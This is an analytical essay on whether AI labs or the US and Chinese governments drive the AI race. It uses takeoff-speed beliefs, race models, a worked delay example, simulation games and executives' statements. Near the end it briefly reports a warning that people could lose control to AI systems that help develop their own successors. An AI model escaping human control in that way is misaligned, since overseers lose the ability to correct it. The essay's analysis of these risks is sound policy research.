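# Do AI Labs or Governments Drive the US–China AI Race? Racing When Firms Expect Faster Progress Than States

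## Who is racing whom, and why expected speed matters

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, and Americans in government, industry and the press commonly describe the two countries as rivals in an "AI race". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level are called frontier labs. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. These companies have commercial rivals, sometimes in the same city, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in San Francisco. So when AI development speeds up, it isn't obvious whether the two governments are pushing their companies to move faster, or the companies are pushing each other and would keep doing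 so if the governments lost interest.

### Three contests under one name

At least three contests go by the name "AI race", and they have different entrants and different prizes.

American labs compete with each other for customers, investors and a small pool of researchers. Several of them also want to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. The historian Niall Ferguson counts around five companies in this contest, though he allows for as few as two or as many as a dozen. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he likens them to the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new and potentially enormous market without a regulator.

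American labs also compete with Chinese labs, but on rather different terms. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, while most of the top American models are closed and customers pay for access. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots and cars. AGI comes up less often, though the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about it. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which Airbnb's chief executive described as good, fast and cheap. Chinese labs are also fast followers, keeping close to the leaders by reusing published ideas, proven methods and the outputs of other models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's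 outputs to copy part of its ability cheaply. Brookings treats this as only part of the explanation for Chinese performance, since the same labs publish technical work that American AI leaders recognise as new.

Washington and Beijing are also competing for national power, but even in this contest "winning" is ambiguous. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory, for which a state would guard its best systems closely, from an economic one, which looks more like a scramble for oil. Washington's main instrument has been export controls, which are government limits on selling or sending goods or technology abroad. They mainly cover advanced chips and the tools for making them, although in June 2026 the Commerce Department also applied them to two of Anthropic's models for a little over two weeks (Internet Governance Project, 2026).

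Neither government has behaved quite like a runner in a sprint to AGI. Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, and Beijing then limited imports of those chips in order to protect its own chipmakers. A state that expected AGI soon, and meant to get there first, would presumably take every good chip it could buy. (One could reply that Beijing is preparing for a longer race, in which dependence on American chips would be fatal. But then it expects a longer race.)

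### Why a few months could matter

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff of months is fast and one of many years is slow. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI will automate AI research. People still direct most of that research, though AI systems do a growing share of the engineering. Once AI can do nearly all of it, a lab can run thousands of copies at once. The copies improve the model, the improved model takes over the research, and each round takes less time than the last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a regime in which the pace of progress depends on the quality of a lab's automated researchers. In that regime, AI-designed hardware may overcome even shortages of chips and energy, and the leader's margin keeps growing. For example, if two labs are three months apart,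 the leader is ahead by three months' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. If automated research makes the leader ten times faster, then in the three months before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

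The argument depends on the follower having to do its own research. If it could copy everything one month late, it would trail by ten months' worth of progress instead of thirty. That is still a large gap, but much faster copying might close it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. They also report a more basic doubt that brilliant ideas can change anything before they pass through procurement and production. However, they suggest that the work of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of the self-reinforcing cycle.

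Expected takeoff speed matters even though the actual speed is unsettled, because companies and governments act now on what they expect. A company that expects a fast takeoff will consider a three-month lead worth enormous sums. A government that expects decades of gradual change has less reason to care about three months and more reason to care about exports, factories and how many firms use the technology. The belief gap is the difference between the takeoff speed that firms expect and the speed that their governments expect.

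A wide belief gap makes it more likely, though not certain, that the labs are the ones racing for AGI, since only they would think it is near. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, points out that an official who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still want to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology, and may take some of the same steps for that reason. The gap also varies over time. According to Transformer, the idea of a fast takeoff became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, and senior members of the Biden administration grew increasingly concerned about AGI, while several of President Trump's advisers have rejected the idea that it is near.

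### The "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh also makes the strongest version of the claim that labs, not states, are racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he writes that the story of a US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger forms of this story circulate almost entirely in the West. He argues that the race to AGI that does exist is between companies, most of them American, and that many of the people who tell the China story stand to gain from it through investment or permissive regulation.

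Decent evidence supports the part about Beijing. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that a race to AGI is under way. These sources are less independent than they look, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are Rendall's two co-authors, and one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article. All of them also rely on Beijing's public actions and statements, where a secret programme would be less visible.

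The thesis that the race "began as" a fiction is also limited in scope. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself acknowledged in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) that the rhetoric of an AI race reflected something real. The paper pointed to research groups competing for scarce talent and to states such as China announcing ambitious goals for global leadership. The thesis therefore concerns a race to AGI and permanent dominance, not the ordinary technological rivalry between the two countries, which is real. It is also a claim about origins, so it could be true even if the race has since become real.

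In the opposing view, the contestants are states. The Internet Governance Project summarises this view, without endorsing it, as a race between "nation-state-led systems of political economy" that include private firms. Much of official Washington talks this way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, rejects what it describes as the administration's premise that AI is a contest with one finish line and one victor. Security scholars often start with the same two states as competitors. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) explore how competition for AGI, particularly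 between the US and China, would affect international stability.

The best argument that governments drive the race rests on their power over the labs more than on their rhetoric. Governments decide who may buy the chips, and in June 2026 a single order from Washington led Anthropic to suspend two models for every user. But a government's power to stop labs doesn't show that it is the reason they race.

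The Internet Governance Project prefers to describe a single global market instead of a race, with American and Chinese firms both supplying technology and users choosing from both. This description fits the competition over cheap open-weight models fairly well, but fits less well with labs that say they are trying to build AGI before anyone else.

### What it would mean to "drive" the race

To say that something drives the race is to make a causal claim, so the natural test is to ask how fast the most capable models would improve without it.

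Suppose the US and Chinese governments ended their AI rivalry tomorrow. They would stop restricting each other's chips, funding AI because the other side is gaining, and demanding dominance, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep competing. The race is lab-driven if models would then keep improving at about the same pace, and state-driven if progress would slow markedly because governments no longer directed, funded or demanded it. "Markedly" has no agreed threshold, but labs would still be the main cause if progress slowed by a tenth, and would not be if it slowed by half.

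Conversely, suppose the governments stay rivals but the companies stop competing, perhaps because they sign a binding agreement on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. If Washington would break up the agreement, or spend heavily to restore the old speed, then state rivalry is enough to sustain a race, even if the labs have mostly driven it so far.

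Both questions matter because the pace might hold if only one rivalry eased, whichever it was. Each rivalry would then be enough to sustain the pace, and anyone who wanted to slow the race would have to deal with both. If the pace would instead fall when either one eased, easing either would help.

In theory, labs can race without any rivalry between states. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a model that contains only firms, and in a large enough market they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Explaining the result for the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda said that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The model can't show how much of the actual race is due to state rivalry.

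Ferguson predicts the opposite result for the first experiment. He argues that less competition between the superpowers would reduce the need for "mafia-like behavior" by the leading American companies. He may be right, but his own analogy weakens his argument, because the five families fight over a market, and the companies would still have a market to fight over after a détente with Beijing.

The test above counts directing, funding and demanding as driving, but not permission. A government can still sustain a race just by declining to stop it. Suppose Washington declines to regulate because it fears China. If the rivalry ended, regulation might follow, and the labs would slow down even though no government had pushed them.

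That points to a third possibility, that each rivalry intensifies the other. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that rhetoric meant for American officials could also persuade Chinese leaders that falling behind would be permanent. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", where American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could become true if enough people act on it.

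### What would count as evidence

Nobody can run either experiment, but governments and companies have both changed course several times, and those changes are partial tests. Some observations would be much more likely under one answer than the other.

| Where to look | Favours labs as the driver | Favours states as the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Firms expect a fast takeoff while officials plan for gradual change | Officials expect a fast takeoff and plan to get there first |
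| Money | Private capital pays for most frontier training | Labs need public funds or contracts that investors would not replace |
| Timing | Labs speed up or pause in response to each other | Labs speed up or pause on government orders |
| Policy changes | The pace holds when Washington softens or hardens towards China | The pace follows Washington's stance |
| Chinese chips | Beijing leaves scarce chips spread across many firms and uses | Beijing concentrates them in a programme to build AGI |

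The table leaves out what companies say about China because an executive who sincerely fears Beijing and one who merely wants lighter rules would say the same things. A company reveals more about its motives when it backs a measure that would hurt its own interests, or when it drops the China argument as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

If the two rivalries feed each other, we should see a company warn about China, Washington act on the warning, Beijing respond, and a company cite that response in the next warning. Any of these steps might have happened without the one before it. For example, Beijing might have acted even if Washington had not. This possibility deserves to be taken seriously because China announced its ambition to lead in AI in its 2017 plan, before most of the American warnings about it.

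## What race models predict when firms expect faster progress than governments

Game theorists can remove a rivalry in a model. They give imagined players a prize and a danger, then work out what each would do if it expected the others to be equally calculating. The results depend heavily on who the players are. Some models use teams of developers and others use countries, but models with both are hard to find.

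### Racing to the precipice

Later authors often start from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; republished in a journal in 2016). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

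Safety can lower a team's score by at most one point, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A careless team gains little ground on a skilled one if µ is 10, but if µ is close to 0, the outcome depends almost entirely on which team is most reckless.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

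The simplest case is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. It also loses something, because it would have won 1/n of the time anyway and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases. That loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal, which gives

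s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. More teams make this number smaller because each team wins less often, and so bears less of the cost of its own carelessness. More enmity makes it smaller because winning is worth more.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weak teams take the risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The leader can set its safety at Δ/e, because the second team could then overtake only by taking more risk than winning is worth to it. When the top two teams are nearly level, the leader can therefore take almost no precautions.

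Setting µ = 2 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, two bitter rivals are perfectly safe at this µ when they know nothing, but the chance of disaster rises to 42% once they can see exactly how they compare. A team that knows its rival is just behind can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race, whereas if it didn't know where it stood, cutting safety would only slightly improve its odds.

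These rules have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot (high µ), adding teams can reduce the danger, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. At µ = 4 and enmity e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When µ and enmity are both low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Complete ignorance of capabilities, however, is never more dangerous than either of these conditions.

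"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described real researchers as close to complete ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Labs that can try each other's models on the day of release presumably know more. The paper proposes merging teams and building trust, for instance by sharing discoveries or working on joint projects. It acknowledges that these remedies can conflict with its finding that more information about capabilities can increase risk, because teams that keep their capabilities secret find it harder to trust each other.

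The model has no variable for takeoff speed, and the closest substitute is enmity (e). A lab that expects a fast takeoff has a high e because it thinks the runner-up will be left with very little, while a lab that expects to catch up in a year has a lower e. With five teams that have no information, raising e from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. The model therefore predicts that labs expecting a fast takeoff will cut safety even without government involvement. It can't predict whether a government would stop them, because it doesn't include one. It also can't show what happens when one player expects a fast takeoff and another doesn't, because every team has the same e.

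### RAND's two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, make the players countries instead. Each of two countries chooses a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which is faster because it moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is somewhere between 0 and 50%. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost K, which covers war, misuse and loss of control. (RAND calls this cost c, but c has another job further on.)

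For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. The expected payoffs for either country are then:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | 60 | 40 − K |
| Accelerate | 80 − K | 60 − K |

If the rival accelerates, matching it always gains 20, however large K is, because the danger is already there. If the rival holds back, accelerating gains 20 − K. So when K is below 20, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would be better off if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In general it occurs when

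(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K.

When K is larger than that, the countries are in a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Neither country gains by breaking mutual restraint, but even an enormous K doesn't guarantee it, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly. Verification may be difficult, since AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and assessments of its capabilities are often wrong.

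A second version of the game adds time. In each round there is some chance h that AGI arrives. If it doesn't, both countries collect ordinary returns from AI and play again. Suppose that a country earns C in such a round when both hold back and F when it accelerates alone. If each country fixes its strategy in advance, mutual restraint is stable when

[h/(1 − h)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − K] < C − F.

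With the payoffs above and K = 10, the second bracket is 10. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, the payoff from restraint has to be 10 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 5%, it has to be only about 0.5 higher. A country that thinks AGI is far away therefore needs much less benefit from restraint to hold back. Threats also work better when AGI seems far away. Countries can agree to hold back until someone cheats and then both accelerate permanently, but this won't deter a country that expects AGI to arrive before the punishment.

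Much of the argument over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of K. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, as the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* emphasises. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, which is close to RAND's coordination game. They reason that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, racing for it would invite a great-power war and increase the danger of losing control of the technology, so the assumption that makes the prize so large also makes K large. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, whereas the usual case for racing treats the opponent's choice as fixed.

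The results of more recent two-country games also depend on how much shared danger the games include. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the US and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome, but cumulative existential risks can create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

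*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a much worse outcome in a race to deploy first. As in Dziuda's model of firms, the catastrophe would hurt a player whether it came first or second, so the harm gives it no reason to let its rival go first. In the paper's "suicide region", players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In RAND's game, the harm can discourage racing because two countries avoid it altogether if both hold back. Whether shared danger restrains players thus depends on whether joint restraint is a real option.

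### When the players disagree

RAND's game assumes that countries set priorities and their companies follow, and that both countries have the same view of the benefits and risks. The first assumption makes the race state-driven from the outset, so the game can't be evidence that states drive it. Abraham and colleagues state both assumptions openly, and list private firms and differing perceptions among the extensions they would like to see.

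Nobody seems to have published a model that treats firms and governments as separate players and lets them disagree about the speed of takeoff, although the literature is so scattered that one could easily have gone unnoticed. Several papers come close. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) lets players disagree about how much investment is needed to prevent a disaster, but not about takeoff speed. It also assumes that all players know each other's beliefs, which is unlikely to hold for Washington and Beijing. *Strategic Preemption* describes a "Saviour Trap" that depends on unequal beliefs, but it doesn't separate firms from governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves the effect of different beliefs to future work.

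A small change to RAND's game suggests how disagreement might affect the race. Suppose one country believes the figures above, so that first place is worth 80 more than second, while the other expects slow progress and thinks the difference is only 4. If the believer accelerates, the sceptic gains just 0.25 × 4 = 1 by matching it. The sceptic would still accelerate in RAND's game, which includes no ordinary expense for doing so. But if accelerating requires money and effort worth 2, the sceptic stays at baseline. So a large enough difference in belief can lead one country to accelerate alone. Whether this lasts depends on whether the believer's behaviour changes the sceptic's mind.

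### A worked example of delay

The gap between a company and its own government needs a different example. The one here is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a published result. Suppose that someone proposes to delay frontier AI development by some months. An actor, which can be a firm or a government, favours the delay if

p(δD − qV) > c.

Here p is the probability the actor assigns to a fast takeoff. If takeoff is fast, the delay reduces the chance of disaster by δ, and a disaster would do harm D. But the delay has probability q of losing the actor its lead, which is worth V to the actor. The last term, c, is the ordinary cost of delay, such as lost revenue or growth, which the actor incurs whether takeoff is fast or slow.

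Let δ = 0.2, D = 100, V = 60 and c = 2. The delay then has to be worth more than 2.

| Who decides, and on what | p | q | p(δD − qV) | Favours delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm, on slowing alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | No |
| The same firm, on all US firms slowing together | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | Yes |
| A government, on the same joint delay | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 | No |

The firm races but would also like someone to stop the race. This is consistent because the firm has an even chance of losing its lead if it slows alone, but only a one in ten chance if both sides slow together. The government agrees with the firm about the joint delay, including its dangers and drawbacks. It refuses only because it thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely, and would agree to the delay if it put the probability of one, p, above 2/14, or about 14%.

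Greater certainty about a fast takeoff makes slowing alone look worse to a firm, because the bracket is negative in that case (20 − 30 = −10). At p = 1, the firm gets −10 from slowing alone and 14 from slowing together. A higher p therefore gives it a stronger incentive to race if others won't slow, and more reason to want a collective slowdown.

The table uses the same δ for the lone delay and the joint one, which overstates the lone firm's payoff. If one lab stops and its rivals carry on, the most dangerous systems arrive almost as soon as before, so its delay probably adds much less safety. With δ = 0.05, the lone firm gets −12.5 instead of −5. Even if it had only a 10% chance of losing its lead, it would get −0.5 and still refuse. A firm might therefore refuse to slow down alone because its delay would achieve so little, as well as because it fears being overtaken.

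The joint delay depends heavily on q, which in that case is mostly the chance that Chinese labs take the lead. The bracket reaches zero at q = 1/3. Above that, no value of p makes delay worthwhile for the firm or the government, and a government that came to expect a fast takeoff would also want to race. Closing the belief gap would then speed up AI development. Convincing officials that takeoff will be fast could therefore slow AI only if q is low.

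The prediction that the government refuses also assumes that it fears a disaster no more than the firm does. This is questionable, because a disaster would hurt the whole population and a government is supposed to count everyone's losses. If D is 300 for the government, the joint delay is worth 0.05 × (60 − 6) = 2.7 to it, and it agrees despite doubting that takeoff will be fast. A firm that counted only its own losses might put D at 50, and would break even on the joint delay. The formula also counts the loss of the lead only if takeoff is fast, but a government that wants to lead in ordinary AI too would lose something in a slow takeoff, which would give it another reason to refuse.

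A firm gets the 7 if everyone slows down, but it would do better still if the others slowed and it didn't, because it would enjoy most of the extra safety and perhaps take the lead too. So the firms need someone to hold them to an agreement to slow down, and the obvious candidate is a government, which values that agreement at only 0.7.

Requests for government help work in much the same way. Suppose a public programme of chips and electricity would cut the chance of losing the lead from 0.5 to 0.3, at a cost of 4. The expected benefit is p × 0.2 × 60, which is 6 at the firm's p and 0.6 at the government's. The firm therefore lobbies for the programme, but the government has no reason to pay for it on these grounds.

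In general, a belief gap makes firms work harder and ask more of the state, including help in winning and perhaps limits on the race that bind everyone. The state provides less of both than the firms' beliefs would justify. It also has little reason to take charge of the race, because doing so is expensive and most of the value lies in a future that officials consider unlikely. If the government is right about p, it is being prudent and the firms are wasting a great deal of money.

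A government that doubts AI will progress quickly can still have reasons to help AI companies, such as jobs, exports and ordinary military uses, but it has fewer reasons to slow them all down. If so, it will tend to give firms some of the help and little of the restraint they ask for.

### Forty-three simulation games

People have acted out races with separate teams for firms and states, though theorists have mostly not modelled such races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise, between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard design, two teams play the US and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team takes up to two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research capacity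 among projects. All teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and they can keep them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced projects lead to "radically transformative AI", roughly AGI or its equivalent.

Firms raced in nearly all the games where research was public. They spent a good deal of time persuading governments that AI safety was important, but put most of their own research into capabilities and tried to get governments to pay for safety. They cut corners as the end of the game approached. Some games included a pause in development before AGI, and these tended to go better. But no team chose to delay deploying its transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

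Governments usually acted late. In some games, officials were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were pursuing transformative AI. When a government took strong action on safety early, it sometimes shifted its attention to other issues in later turns. These governments looked a lot like the sceptical government in the delay example, except that their players were often interested in AI risk before the game.

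Purely commercial races developed when governments left companies alone. In most games, states raced through their companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, states competed directly, which often required nationalisation because the companies were so far ahead in research. China's players nationalised readily, and in many games they sat down unprompted with the Chinese company's players to plan their moves together. American governments more often formed public–private partnerships, typically late in the game, and the company often kept the final decision about deployment. American firms also expected something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation.

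Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that cooperation usually came from the top, through nationalisation or partnerships, and was fragile even then. In the few games where the parties agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected.

The designers wrote some of these results into the rules. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they set AI progress to run faster than they expected, though they later found the faster pace more accurate. An American government that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks, which stood for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. So the games aren't independent evidence that Washington reacts slowly or that nationalisation is harder in the US. The firms' behaviour is somewhat better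 evidence, since the rules allowed them to delay.

The record of the games is also thin. The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they compared notes over the years, so their accounts are not independent. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, and many felt more at ease playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The claim that Chinese firms follow the state may therefore reflect what players in Cambridge or London believe about China. Players also faced no real consequences, so they might take more risks than real executives do. Or they might talk about safety more, because an interest in it drew them to the game.

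Cooperation in repeated games often breaks down when players know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a defection after it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) avoided this by giving each race at least five rounds and then a constant chance of ending after every further round. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their appetite for risk didn't by itself explain how often they chose the unsafe option. Their early habits, their opponent's moves and the fear of falling behind also mattered. This supports the idea that competition can make fairly cautious people reckless, even in a game without politics. But an unsafe choice in the experiment raised only the participant's own risk of a setback. A lab that cuts corners also puts other people at risk, so it has even less reason of its own to stop.

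## What firms, Washington and Beijing say they expect

In the worked example of delay, the firm estimated a 50% chance of a fast takeoff and the government estimated 5%. Real executives and officials almost never give such numbers. They say when they expect AI to reach some milestone, or how important it will be, and neither implies that they expect a fast takeoff. An official might expect AGI in 2028, for example, but think it would improve only gradually after that. So most of the evidence for a belief gap is indirect. A forecast that AGI is decades away is more informative than a forecast that it is near, because someone who thinks it is decades away has no reason to plan for a fast takeoff soon.

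### The labs' dates

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has probably explained his expectations at greater length than any other head of a frontier lab. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". AI has become more capable fairly steadily as developers have used more computing power. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if that pattern held for another year or two (until 2027 or 2028), the likely result would be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He added that AI's ability to build better AI might speed up economic growth even further.

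Amodei also said that a country with such AI, facing one three years behind, could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because three years is a long gap. Aschenbrenner's claim was about a lead of months, and an official who expects steady progress could accept Amodei's claim without accepting Aschenbrenner's.

Amodei thinks there is a belief gap. He complains that for years he and others could hardly get most policymakers to act on AI, because policymakers judged it by what it could do at the time. By June he found them more open, but he thought their early measures were at least a year behind the technology. But he makes the same complaint about most companies, so the gap he describes isn't simply between industry and the state.

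In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that they would build an "automated AI researcher". They believed AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the company's research alongside its staff by March 2028, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. They were forecasting rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff, which requires AI to do nearly all the research. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast.

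Altman tends to go further than his company's plan. In July he claimed that AI had reached the singularity, usually defined as the point after which it advances too fast for people to follow, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). That autumn he told a conference in Abu Dhabi that since the start of the year AI had gone from being less intelligent than the best scientists in most cases to being more intelligent in most cases. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, a Bulgarian report, noted that he gave no evidence for this. On 1 December he said that progress had sped up sharply in 2026 and he expected it to speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). It's hard to see how the singularity can have arrived in 2026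 if AI will do only part of OpenAI's research in 2028. The plan is probably the better guide to what the company expects, since its staff have to work towards it.

Executives benefit from predicting fast progress. OpenAI published its plan on the day it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and 凤凰网 doubted that this was a coincidence. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

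But salesmanship can't explain everything the labs say. In the June essay, Amodei also asked for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release. These rules would bind Anthropic too, and a company that privately expected slow progress would have little reason to want them, unless it hoped they would hurt its rivals more. Some warnings also come from people with no company to promote. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reported in September that both men thought something terrifying could happen within months. Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, later pledged to donate his equity, according to *AI #195* by the AI commentator Zvi.

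Altman has also said things that don't help to sell AI. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that in November he warned it would be "very bad" if AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. He was discussing how people might lose control to AI systems that help to develop their own successors. That is much closer to a statement about takeoff than any date for AGI is, though he didn't say how quickly it might happen.

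Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, sounded less impressed, remarking in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. How much he disagrees with Amodei depends on what he had expected, since even very fast progress could fall short of high expectations. Still, Meta spends enormous sums on AI, so he had no obvious reason to play the progress down.

The labs' beliefs can matter even if they aren't sure of a fast takeoff. In November Zvi, who worries a great deal about AI, wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. In the delay example, the government would have changed its mind if it had put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 14%. A firm that shares Zvi's view could easily put the probability higher than that, while a sceptical official puts it lower.

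### Washington changes its mind

Officials under President Biden were the most likely to have shared the labs' expectations. According to Transformer, three ideas spread through Washington after ChatGPT: AGI was near, takeoff would be fast, and whoever had AGI first would dominate for good. If senior officials believed all three, their expectations differed little or not at all from the labs'.

The evidence that Biden officials expected AGI soon is thin. Transformer quotes none of them on when AGI would come or how fast it would then improve. It relies partly on Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's "high command" came back to China. But officials can be obsessed with China without expecting AGI soon. The administration's chip controls are inconclusive too, since it introduced the first broad set in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT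 was released. Worries about AGI may have played some part even then. Jason Matheny, one of the people WIRED credited with laying the groundwork for the controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford.

Officials and labs may also have learned these ideas from the same people. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, had funded two of the research organisations that Transformer lists as influences on the administration. It had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. The foundation is Transformer's main funder too, so the magazine had no obvious motive to exaggerate its influence. If officials and labs did learn from the same people, their agreement is weak evidence that both were right, and it is less clear that the state came to its view of the race by itself.

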